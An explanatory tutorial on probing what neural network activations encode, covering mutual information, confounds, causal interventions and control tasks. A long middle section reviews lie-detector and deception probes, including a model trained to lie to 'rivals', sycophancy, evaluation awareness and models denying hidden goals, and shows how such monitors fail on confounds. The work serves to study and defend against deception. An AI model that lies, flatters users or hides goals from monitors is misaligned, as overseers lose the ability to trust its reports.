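# How to test what information a model's internal states and outputs carry

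## Four different claims about carrying information

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers as it turns an input into an output. Researchers who study these numbers often conclude that a network "encodes" the grammar of a sentence or "represents" the layout of a game board. Neuroscientists draw similar conclusions from recordings of brain cells. These verbs are ambiguous. "The network encodes X" may mean that someone could in principle work out X from the numbers, that X is easy to read off from them, that the network relies on X, or that the numbers stand for X. In practice, one of these claims can be true when another is false, and an experiment that supports one may not support the others.

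### Inside a language model

A tokenizer splits a language model's input text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the text is "The keys near the cabinet" and each word is one token. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the sixth token. The softmax function then turns these logits into probabilities. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If the logit of "are" is 2 higher than that of "is", then "are" is about 7.4 times as probable (e² ≈ 7.4).

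Between the text and the logits lies a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each token starts out as a list of numbers, its embedding, and every layer adds something to that list. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one position in the text to another, and a small network called an MLP transforms the numbers at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step from one layer to the next as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation:

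$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the list after that layer's attention has added its output but before the MLP has. Because layers add to the running total, researchers treat it as a shared channel and call it the residual stream. The list of numbers at one layer and one position is an activation, or internal state. The model computes its logits from the last layer's activation at the last position.

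In models that generate text, attention lets a position receive information from earlier tokens but not later ones. To choose correctly between "are" and "is", the model therefore needs information about the subject's grammatical number to reach the activation at "cabinet" by the last layer. "Keys" is plural, but the nearest noun is singular, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get it wrong. Whether a given layer carries the subject's number at the position of "cabinet" is a convenient test case because the question is small and the correct number is known for every sentence.

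### Mutual information

Information theory gives "carrying information" an exact sense. The entropy $H(T)$ of a property $T$ measures how uncertain it is before anyone looks, in bits. If half the sentences in a test set have a plural subject, the uncertainty about the subject's number is 1 bit, that of a fair coin. The mutual information between $T$ and an activation $R$ is the average amount by which seeing $R$ lowers the uncertainty:

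$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

The mutual information is 1 bit if the activation always determines the number, and 0 if it leaves the two answers equally likely. If each activation makes one answer 90 percent likely, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proposed mutual information as the quantity researchers estimate when they train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations.

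The figure depends on the inputs as well as the network. In a test set where every subject is plural, $H(T)$ is zero, so no activation can carry information about $T$.

### The claims and the levels

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes four aspects of what their fields mean by "representation". An internal state may carry information, the information may be useful for some goal of the system, it may be in a usable format, and the system may use it. The review builds three levels from these aspects. At Level 1, any state that carries information about something counts as a representation of it. At Level 2, the information must also bear on a goal or have a format that a later stage could use. At Level 3, the state must have a causal effect downstream.

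Each level suits different research, so the levels are not a ranking. When the team informally polled visitors to a conference poster in 2024, some said they thought about representation at a higher level than their published work, and nobody reported the reverse.

Usefulness depends on the task. The texture of a maze's walls is no use to a rat looking for the way through, and becomes useful if the rat wants to climb out. Once an experimenter has fixed the task, three things remain to test, and the question of what a state stands for comes on top of them:

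1. The information is present: the activation and the property are statistically dependent.
2. It is in a usable format: a readout of some stated, limited kind can recover the property.
3. The system uses it: the trace of the property in the activation makes a difference to what the system does.
4. The state is about it: the state stands for this property rather than for something that goes along with it.

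### Presence is a weak claim

Level 1 lets a researcher discard states that are unrelated to a property, and it provides a first link between a system's internal states and the world. But almost everything meets this standard. Baker and colleagues note that under it, a person's heart rate represents excitement. By the same standard, a cell in the visual cortex that fires when a bright patch borders a dark one simultaneously represents an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture.

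For neural networks there is a further difficulty, the data processing inequality. If $S$ is the sentence and $f$ is any function of it, then

$$I(T;S) \geq I(T;f(S))$$

Anyone who has the sentence can compute the activation from it, and so can make every guess that someone with only the activation could make. Processing can preserve or lose information about the input but cannot add any, so any information a deep layer carries about the subject's number was already in the five words.

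Networks also lose surprisingly little. Pimentel and colleagues assume that a model never produces exactly the same activation for two different sentences, which is a mild assumption given how many values a long list of real numbers can take. It follows that the mapping has an inverse, and that the activations contain exactly as much about any property as the sentence itself. They proved this for BERT, a language model from 2018, under the heading "You Know Nothing, BERT". Nothing in the argument depends on training, so a network with random weights would do as well if its activations were unique too. (They set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic.)

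Neuroscientists call this mistake "decoding from the retina", as Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) note in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*. A powerful enough decoder could identify objects from retinal signals, but that would not show that the retina recognises objects. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, raise the same problem for "world models", internal states from which a simple function recovers the situation behind the data. If the function is very complicated, its success mostly shows that the input contained the answer and that the network did not destroy it. They therefore call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function of the raw input would recover the same information.

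The bound applies to the whole sentence, so the mutual information at a single position can still rise from one layer to the next. Before the first layer, the activation at "cabinet" is just the embedding of "cabinet", which is the same whether the text began with "The key" or "The keys". It carries 0 bits about whether the subject is singular or plural. Attention can then bring that information over from the second position, which raises the mutual information at "cabinet". Finding the subject's number at "cabinet" in layer 10 therefore shows something about how the model routes information, but not much. If activations are unique, the first attention step that lets through any trace of "keys", even in the ninth decimal place, is enough to provide the full bit.

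### Usable for whom?

A difference in the ninth decimal place is unlikely to help the rest of the network. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) accounts for this by measuring only the uncertainty that a given family of predictors can remove. For example, an intercepted message in cipher may contain the enemy's full plans, which an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could extract, but it gives a realistic eavesdropper almost no usable information. If the family includes every possible function, the measure equals mutual information. With a limited family, computation such as deciphering the message can create usable information, so the data processing inequality no longer holds.

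For example, let $a$ and $b$ be independent fair bits. One unit of a layer stores $a$, and a second unit stores 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ and 0 if they agree. The two units together determine $b$, so the layer carries 1 bit about it. But neither unit alone carries any information about $b$, and a linear readout, which converts a weighted sum of the units into a probability, can do no better than predict 50 percent every time, so the information usable by linear readouts is 0 bits. If the next layer compares the two units and stores $b$ in a single unit, a linear readout can recover the whole bit.

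This is Level 2 work, which gives what Baker and colleagues call a "how possibly" explanation. It shows how a system could do its task with the states it has, and why it needs intermediate layers even though they add no information. The explanation is only as good as its assumption about how the system decodes those states. Linear readouts are the convention, but Ivanova and colleagues object that most transformations between layers of a language model are nonlinear, so a linear probe may be a poor stand-in for the next layer. A failed readout is therefore ambiguous, because the property may be present in another format. Even when a readout succeeds, the system may not use the information.

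### A network that ignores what it carries

In the smallest example of an idle state, the network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are again independent fair bits. It copies them into two hidden units, $h_1 = x_1$ and $h_2 = x_2$, and outputs $h_1$.

The hidden layer carries 1 bit about $x_2$, which is very easy to read because $x_2$ has its own unit. For the input (1, 0), the hidden units are (1, 0) and the output is 1. We can intervene on the second unit by overwriting it while the rest of the network runs as usual. The output stays at 1 whether we set that unit to 1 or to 500. If we overwrite the first unit with 0 instead, the output drops to 0. Changing $h_2$ never alters the output for the other three inputs either, although every readout of $x_2$ succeeds.

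It matters that the bits are independent. If $x_2$ agreed with $x_1$ nine times out of ten, $h_2$ would carry 0.53 bits of information about the output but still not affect it. In that case $x_1$ would be a confound, a second property that varies with the one being tested and could produce the same result.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a slightly larger example. A network adds three integers using three hidden units, which hold the sum of the first two integers, the sum of all three, and the third integer alone. For the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. The output weights pass on only the middle unit, though the values make it look as if the network first adds 1 and 2 and then adds 3. A probe would find the sum of the first two integers with perfect accuracy, even though that sum has no effect on the output.

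These networks are contrived, but there is some evidence that training produces similar ones. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes decode the count well from the tokens that cover the objects, but swapping in activations from another image no longer affects the prediction. In the middle layers, swapping the activations of those tokens flips the prediction, even though probes recover little about the count from them. The middle-layer result is evidence against treating a probe's failure as proof that the activations are irrelevant. Either the count is there in a format the probe cannot decode, or those tokens carry an intermediate signal that later layers use to compute it.

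*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the features in language models that a probe weights most with those that most affect a model's choice between "True" and "False". Many of the probe's features appear to carry information that the probe can read without influencing the model's choice, although a smaller set influences both the probe and the model.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed six Pythia models through training. After 1,000 steps, a probe could already distinguish the target variable's two values almost perfectly in every model. But in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage, adding the probe's direction to the activation had no effect distinguishable from that of adding a random direction, and in four of the other five it lowered the right answer's score. The paper is a preprint by a single author at a company, and it tests a deliberately simple intervention,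 which adds one direction at one layer. The result suggests that a direction can be good for reading a variable without being good for steering the model. The models may still have used the variable in some other form.

Interventions belong to Level 3, where the explanation becomes a "how actually" one. The fusiform face area, a region of the human brain, has this kind of support, since electrical stimulation there produces face-like percepts and damage impairs face recognition. This level also has limits, because a test of present effects can miss a state whose effects come mostly later. For example, a foreign phrase that someone has memorised by sound alone does almost nothing now but will matter once they learn the language.

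### What the state is about

Suppose that in "The keys near the cabinet are", changing the activation at "cabinet" reliably turns "are" into "is". The activation may equally represent the grammatical number of the subject, the number of the first noun, or the form of the coming verb. All three are plural in this sentence, so all three interpretations predict the same result.

The frog is the standard example of how long such a question can stay open. Cells in its optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, respond to small dark moving spots and trigger the snap at prey. Researchers have known this for decades but, as Baker and colleagues report, still disagree on whether the cells represent "frog food" or "small moving objects". More data on the cells' causal role may not help, because both descriptions fit that role.

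Better inputs can rule out some accounts of what the state stands for. In "Near the cabinets the key", the first noun is plural and the subject is singular, which separates a state that tracks the first noun's number from one that tracks the subject's. A past-tense verb such as "fell" has the same form for singular and plural subjects, so a state that tracks only the verb's form would not differ between them. Choosing among the remaining accounts requires a view about what makes a state stand for one thing rather than another, and assumptions about the system's goal.

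| Claim | For the subject's number at "cabinet" | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The activation differs in some way between singular and plural subjects | Estimate the mutual information with the most powerful probe available |
| In a usable format | A simple readout recovers the number | Train a probe from a restricted family, on inputs that rule out confounds |
| Used downstream | The number in the activation affects the choice between "are" and "is" | Change the activation and measure the difference between the two logits |
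| What the state is about | The state stands for the subject's number and not, say, for the coming verb form | Use inputs and interventions that separate the candidates, and state the criterion for "about" |

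## Choosing inputs that separate a property from its confounds

Every test in that table compares activations from inputs that differ in some property. If the inputs also differ in something else, no later step can show which difference produced the result. So the first step is to write inputs in which the property varies while everything else stays fixed or varies independently of it.

### Minimal pairs

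Two inputs that differ in a single feature, such as "The key near the cabinet" and "The keys near the cabinet", form a minimal pair. According to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), Marvin and Linzen brought minimal pairs to language models in 2018, checking whether a model gives the grammatical sentence of each pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. BLiMP, a benchmark from 2020, contains 67,000 such pairs.

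The method also works for activations. If two prompts are identical except for one token, any difference in a later activation must come from that token. Shalev Merin (2026) used this in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* to look for a single digit. For a number in each of 77 school maths problems, Shalev Merin wrote ten copies of the prompt that differed only in the number's last digit, then subtracted their average activation from each copy's to remove everything they shared. At the last token of the prompt, a probe trained on the remainder identified the digit with an average accuracy of 0.79 to 0.88 in three models and 0.92 to 0.97 in a fourth, compared with 0.10 for guessing. An ordinary probe, which is given one prompt at a time, reached at most 0.27, or 0.52 when trained on 45,000 questions.

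So the digit was there, but anyone who relied on the ordinary probe would probably have concluded that it wasn't. Successful probes can also mislead. Every token that Shalev Merin varied left a trace at the last position, even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence. If a probe recovers the sum of two numbers there, the probe itself may be combining traces of the two numbers, which the model may never have added.

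A pair that is minimal in words can still differ in several properties at once, as the "key" and "keys" phrases do.

### Crossed designs and matched controls

A crossed design includes every combination of the values of two properties. To separate the subject's number (singular or plural) from the nearest noun's number, it uses four phrases: "The key near the cabinet", "The keys near the cabinet", "The key near the cabinets" and "The keys near the cabinets". If the dataset contains each phrase equally often, the nearest noun's number doesn't predict the subject's number, so a probe that picks up only the nearest noun's number gets 50 percent right. If the dataset contained only the first and last phrases, the same probe would get 100 percent.

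*Before the Choice* (2026), which studies how language models represent future steps, describes pairs of small worlds that swap the roles of two states on a path the model does not take. In one world, the first state leads towards a reward and the second to a dead end, and in the other world it is the reverse. The labels and the model's chosen action stay the same, so a probe that always picks the same state is right in only one of the two worlds. Shalev Merin similarly changes only the operation, from a + b to a − b, and checks whether the activations change accordingly.

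Some confounds are hard to vary separately from the construction being tested. Many syntactic rules link words that are far apart, so a mechanism that looks syntactic might just handle long distances. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) controls for this with sentences that link a capital city to its country over a similar distance but require world knowledge instead of syntax. The study also varies the words within each construction so that a mechanism tied to a single word, such as "who", isn't mistaken for a general one.

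### Truth and compliance

Probes for truth and deception show how much the choice of inputs matters. Researchers hope to use them to detect when a language model states something it has the information to recognise as false.

Such probes are usually scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen true answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. For example, if a probe gives two true answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two false answers 0.6 and 0.2, three of the four true-false pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. A score of 0 means the probe separates the two groups perfectly but ranks every pair backwards. Scores far below 0.5 are often a sign of a confound.

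One candidate is compliance, since a model that people ask for facts complies by telling the truth. The table shows how the two can come apart:

| | Answer complies with the instruction | Answer breaks the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | Asked for a fact: "Oxygen has the symbol O" | Told always to answer No, then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O: "Yes" |
| False answer | Told always to answer No, then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O: "No" | Asked for a fact: "Oxygen has the symbol Ne" |

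Suppose a dataset fills only the top-left and bottom-right cells. A probe that responds only to truth and a probe that responds only to compliance then give the same scores, and both have an AUROC of 1 for truth. More data from the same two cells can't separate them. Adding examples from the top-right cell can, because the truth probe scores them high and the compliance probe scores them low. With all four cells in equal numbers, the compliance probe's AUROC for truth falls to 0.5. On the top-right and bottom-left cells alone, it is 0.

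It is better to include both crossed cells in the training data, namely true answers that break the instruction and false answers that follow it. If only the true answers that break the instruction are added, the rule "anything except a false answer that breaks the instruction" fits every label as well as truth does.

### A truth probe that ranked answers backwards

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which the system prompt, the standing instruction before a conversation, states a secret bit. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for it. The task requires the model to tell allies the true bit and rivals the opposite. On ally trials the true bit and the required answer always agree, so a probe trained only on those trials could be tracking either one. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. The model replies with one of two letters whose meaning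 changes from trial to trial, so the output letter isn't aliased with them too.

Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, until it lied to rivals every time. The truth probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials over three training runs. The prescribed answer on rival trials is the opposite of the true bit, so the AUROCs for the two must sum to 1, and the same scores predict the prescribed answer with an AUROC of 0.994. The low AUROC therefore does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of trial recovered the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000.

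The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so crossing the labels may not explain the whole gain. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may have found a leftover copy of it. When the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, the probe could recover it only in much later layers. This is evidence against simple copying, but no model lied reliably in that version. There is also little evidence that the model uses what the second probe found. Adding the probe's direction to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the layers and strengths tested.

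Ordinary validation would not have detected the aliasing. In a related test on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, Jayabahu compared a probe trained on one prompt with a probe carried over from another. Both correctly classified every ally trial kept out of training. On the same rival trials, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second had an AUROC of 0.986.

### Personas and three confounder datasets

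Published lie detectors have similar gaps. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing 15 personas who deny established facts, including a flat-earther, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a wizard from Harry Potter. The 8,916 responses pair a true answer from the default assistant with a false one from the persona. The paper defines a lie by what the default assistant would say, so a model playing the wizard counts as lying even when it stays in character.

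On Llama 3.3 70B, the earlier probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.196 to 0.941, with most above 0.86, and a new probe that the team trained reached 0.980. But every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the prompt. The team therefore placed both the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt, as if the model had written them. The earlier probes' AUROCs then ranged from 0.325 to 0.901, and the new probe's was 0.976.

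Three more datasets each set truth against one suspected confound. The likelihood dataset uses prompts containing a quiz that rewards wrong answers, until a wrong answer is the more probable continuation. The persona belief dataset has a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and the prompt leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her. The compliance dataset asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets and offers "(13)" or "[11]", so only the wrong answer follows the instruction about brackets.

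The compliance test did the most damage. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on it, and the exception was the probe that had scored 0.196 on the personas. These are the results for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training data of the probe | Personas, each answer after its own prompt | Personas, both answers after the persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
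| Statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The new probe's extra questions fill the crossed cells of the two-by-two table. Adding them, without any new topic, raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000 and the shared-prompt score from 0.885 to 0.975. The team designed the training data to remove the compliance confound, so the perfect compliance score is unsurprising and not enough evidence on its own. The persona scores are better evidence because no personas appeared in training.

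The team also tested whether probes fail on any answer pasted into an unnatural place. With both answers after the default assistant prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991, so pasting alone does not explain its score of 0.328. But on Gemma 4 31B, the same kind of probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confounder tests and only 0.171 with both answers after the persona prompt. At least one unidentified confound probably remains.

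### Held-out wording

A dataset can also fail because all its examples are phrased the same way. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) attributes 70.6 percent of the variance in its deception probes' performance to the choice of instruction pair used for training.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) isolates this effect for evaluation awareness, which means that a model internally registers that it is being tested. The standard method takes the average activation on prompts that announce a test and subtracts the average on prompts that resemble ordinary use. The result is a direction, and researchers have built truth directions the same way. Noël paired each of six test framings with each of six ordinary-use framings around identical task text, giving 36 versions of the direction. Two directions from the same pair of framings but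 different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Across different pairs, the cosine was 0.37, or about 68 degrees.

The wording even determined whether larger models seemed more aware of being tested. Across four Qwen2.5 models, measured awareness correlated positively with model size in 21 of the 36 versions and negatively in the other 15. Four models is a small sample, but both signs also appeared in two other model families. Adding framings makes the comparison more reliable, while adding test items barely helps. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison needs about nine framings, on a favourable assumption about how much the models really differ.

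In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on answers to factual questions under honest and deceptive system prompts, then asked the models to answer in eight styles, including pirate, Shakespearean and sarcastic. On the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.993 to an average of 0.485. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data, and the probe averaged 0.983 on the other four.

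The main reply to the failures above is that the training data were too narrow and that better inputs improve the probe. Kumar's improvement is smaller than it looks, because the second experiment used a different layer, where the probe without the extra styles already averaged 0.921 on the same four styles. Also, in 29 to 41 percent of the "deceptive" examples, the model may have answered correctly despite its instructions. The probe scored these just like successful lies, so it may have become better at recognising a deceptive prompt in any style without detecting false answers at all.

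### Held-out topics and broader data

Testing on new topics helps only if the confound does not carry over to them. *Rift* (2026) trains a probe on lies about one subject, such as geography, and tests it on another, such as science. But every lie follows the same role-play template and every honest answer follows a short, direct question, so the probe may have learned the template, as the paper acknowledges.

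In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, worked well on the other four, but nearly all failed on two kinds of lying. In the first, sycophancy, the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. The controls for these lies had the same question and user biography, and differed only in the answer the user favoured and the model's response. In the second, the user asks the model to play a dishonest person, so true statements defy expectations. Probes trained on all the domains together scored high on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a failure to transfer does not show that a general truth direction is missing, since a narrowly trained probe may not find it.

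In the crossed case, Ying and colleagues count the *true* statement as the lie, because the user expected a false one. Under von Klinski and colleagues' definition, the false statement would be the lie. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 under one definition has an AUROC of 0.05 under the other on the same examples, so anyone who includes crossed examples has to choose a definition of lying.

The broadest attempt so far is FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families that Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) present in *Telling FIBS*. They balanced it by label and controlled for length and number of messages. In most families, the assistant's first answer can be honest or deceptive, as can its reply to a later question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and all four combinations appear. "Yes" is honest after a true answer and a lie after a false one, so the word alone doesn't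 show whether the reply is deceptive. Performance on a separate test involving agents with hidden side tasks was still improving at the full size of the training set.

Natarajan and colleagues had found that a single universal probe raised AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight raised it by 0.108. They recommended separate probes for different threats. The FIBS results suggest to me that the universal probe's small gain was partly due to limits of the data and of simple probes, though the two studies ran different tests.

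FIBS also includes an unusually strict matched control, in which two models give the same denial of a hidden goal. The denial is a lie for one model and true for the other, and a probe separated the two cases with an AUROC of 0.995. The probe can't rely on the wording, but it could be detecting which model is speaking, since each model has only one label. A second test avoids this by comparing a single model's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it lacks. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, but only 0.63 for the worst. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the goal. They have some evidence for this, but they looked for it after the probe had failed.

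### Checking someone else's dataset

1. Write down what else differs between the two classes: prompt, length, format, topic, likelihood, compliance, and which model wrote the text.
2. Draw the two-by-two table for the property and each serious confound, and count the examples in every cell. An empty crossed cell means that the data cannot separate the two.
3. Train a classifier on the text alone. In Noël's case, word counts separated the test set with an AUROC of 0.993, so a high probe score there says little about the model's internal states.
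4. Look at how the authors split the data. Near-copies of a training example should not be in the test set, and whole templates and topics should be held out, not just individual sentences.
5. Ask how many wordings the authors tried, and whether they report a score for each.
6. Check the labels against what the model actually did. An instruction to lie does not guarantee a lie.
7. If an AUROC is well below 0.5, look for a property that runs opposite to the intended one before concluding that the information is gone.
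8. If the authors repaired a failing probe, check that they kept the layer and the amount of training data the same, and that they tested it against a confound they had not trained it to ignore.

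## Training a classifier to read a property from activations

Once the inputs separate a property from its confounds, a researcher can train a probe to predict the property from the activations. The network stays frozen, so training changes only the probe's weights.

### The procedure

For the subject's number at "cabinet", the steps are:

1. Run every phrase through the network and store the activation together with its label, singular or plural.
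2. Choose the position to suit the claim. At "keys", the word itself gives the number away, so "cabinet" is the better test.
3. Train a separate probe for each layer and report all the scores. Barez and colleagues ask for the trend across layers as well as the peak.
4. Split the examples into training, validation and test sets, with different nouns and templates in each. Make every choice on the validation set, including the choice of layer, and use the test set once. The best of 40 noisy test scores is too high on average.
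5. Fit a linear probe and, if there is a reason to, a small non-linear one.
6. Compare the scores with the baselines below, and repeat everything with other random seeds and splits.

A linear probe turns an activation $h$ into a probability for each class:

$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

$W$ holds one row of weights per class, and $b$ holds one number per class. Training adjusts both to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability the probe assigns to the right answer. With two classes, the formula reduces to logistic regression, where a single weighted sum determines the probability. For example, if the weighted sum for "plural" is 2, the probability of "plural" is 0.88.

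The usual non-linear probe is an MLP with one hidden layer, $\text{softmax}(W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 h))$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For activations of 1,024 numbers and 45 classes, an MLP with 1,000 hidden units has about 1.07 million parameters, compared with about 46,000 for a linear probe.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline always predicts the most common class. If 80 percent of the subjects are singular, it gets 80 percent right without using the activations. Scores are also noisy when the test set is small. On 100 examples split evenly between two classes, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a score of 57 percent is weak evidence that a classifier does better than chance.

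A second baseline gives the probe only the input words. Pimentel and colleagues compared how well probes predicted a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from BERT's activations and from fastText embeddings, which represent a word by the same numbers in every sentence. In English, the part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, of which 0.39 remained with the fastText embedding and 0.23 with BERT's activation. The context therefore added only 0.16 bits, and BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the estimated gain was −0.13 bits. The true gain can't be negative, because under the uniqueness assumption BERT's activation also determines the word. The estimate was negative because the probe had limited training data and didn't learn to use all the available information.

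The third baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture. Random weights still mix information from neighbouring words, and a probe can use that mixture. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers on top of its word embeddings. A linear probe predicted the part of speech with 97.2 percent accuracy from the first layer and 96.6 percent from the second. With an untrained recurrent layer in their place, accuracy was still 96.3 percent. The gap was larger on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on in the sentence's grammatical tree. Accuracy there was 79.9 percent from the untrained layer and 89.7 percent from the first trained layer.

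Here the word embeddings came from the trained model, and only the layer above them was random. The comparison therefore measures what training added above the embeddings. Anyone who reports such a baseline should say which weights they randomised, because a fully random network is easier to beat.

### When the probe learns the task itself

The untrained layer had learned nothing about grammar from context, so much of its score must come from the word embeddings and the probe. Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on nearly 40,000 labelled sentences. If a large probe can tell from an activation which word it belongs to, it can memorize that "walk" is usually a verb. Its accuracy then reflects what the probe memorized, and the network may not represent verbs as a category.

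Hewitt and Liang's control task measures how well a probe can do this. The researcher draws a random tag for every word in the vocabulary, with the same frequencies as the real tags, and gives every occurrence of the word that tag regardless of context. "Walk" might always be an adjective and "the" always a number. A probe of the same design then trains on the same activations with these labels. Grammar is no help, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

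$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

Suppose a large probe gets 97 percent on the real task and 92 percent on the control task, so its selectivity is 5 points. A smaller probe that gets 95 and 70 percent has a selectivity of 25 points. The large probe is slightly more accurate, but it can memorise arbitrary labels for most words, so memorisation could explain most of its success. Memorisation is a weaker explanation for the smaller probe's success.

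Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo's first layer show a similar pattern:

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

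Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity at the time, but it did not improve this MLP's selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

High selectivity does not by itself make a probe good. A probe that scores only 60 percent on the real task and 30 percent on the control task has a selectivity of 30 points. On the grammatical-tree task, the MLP had a selectivity of −0.7 points and an accuracy of 92.3 percent, while a simpler probe had a selectivity of 6.6 points and an accuracy of 89.0 percent. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the simpler probe could not extract some of the information about trees, and that an MLP may be the better choice in such cases.

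### What the control task controls for

In a control task, each word must keep the same random label in every example. If every example gets its own random label, no probe of any size can beat chance on new examples, and selectivity is just the margin over chance. Barez and colleagues omit this condition when they describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. The 2025 paper *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* includes it, and assigns each unique word one random part of speech. Because a probe can only memorise the labels of words it saw in training, a test set made up entirely of new words rules out memorisation of individual words even without a control task. Such a split is the more direct test for grammatical number, where "keys" is plural in every sentence.

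Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives each word only one tag, so the best possible solution is a lookup table. They also ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising, when learning words is part of learning a language.

Another objection is that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang attribute it to the probe alone, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that it dropped substantially when the probes read a random model's activations. Hewitt and Liang's own results show the opposite pattern, with the linear probe's control accuracy higher on the untrained layer (75.7 percent) than on ELMo's first layer (71.2 percent). Selectivity therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can identify words from the activations.

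Selectivity matters when comparing layers. A linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 points, compared with 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe uses it as a shortcut. The selectivity scores are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it.

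The method is still used despite these objections. In 2026, Barez and colleagues proposed six reporting standards for probes, the first of which is a control-task baseline.

### Description length

Hewitt and Liang had to search by hand for a probe size that gave good selectivity. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid this search by measuring how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy.

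Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, each label takes $\log_2 K$ bits, where $K$ is the number of classes. If they share a good probe, a label takes only $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe gives it, so a label with $p = 0.9$ takes about 0.15 bits. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it. The minimum description length is the smallest total number of bits.

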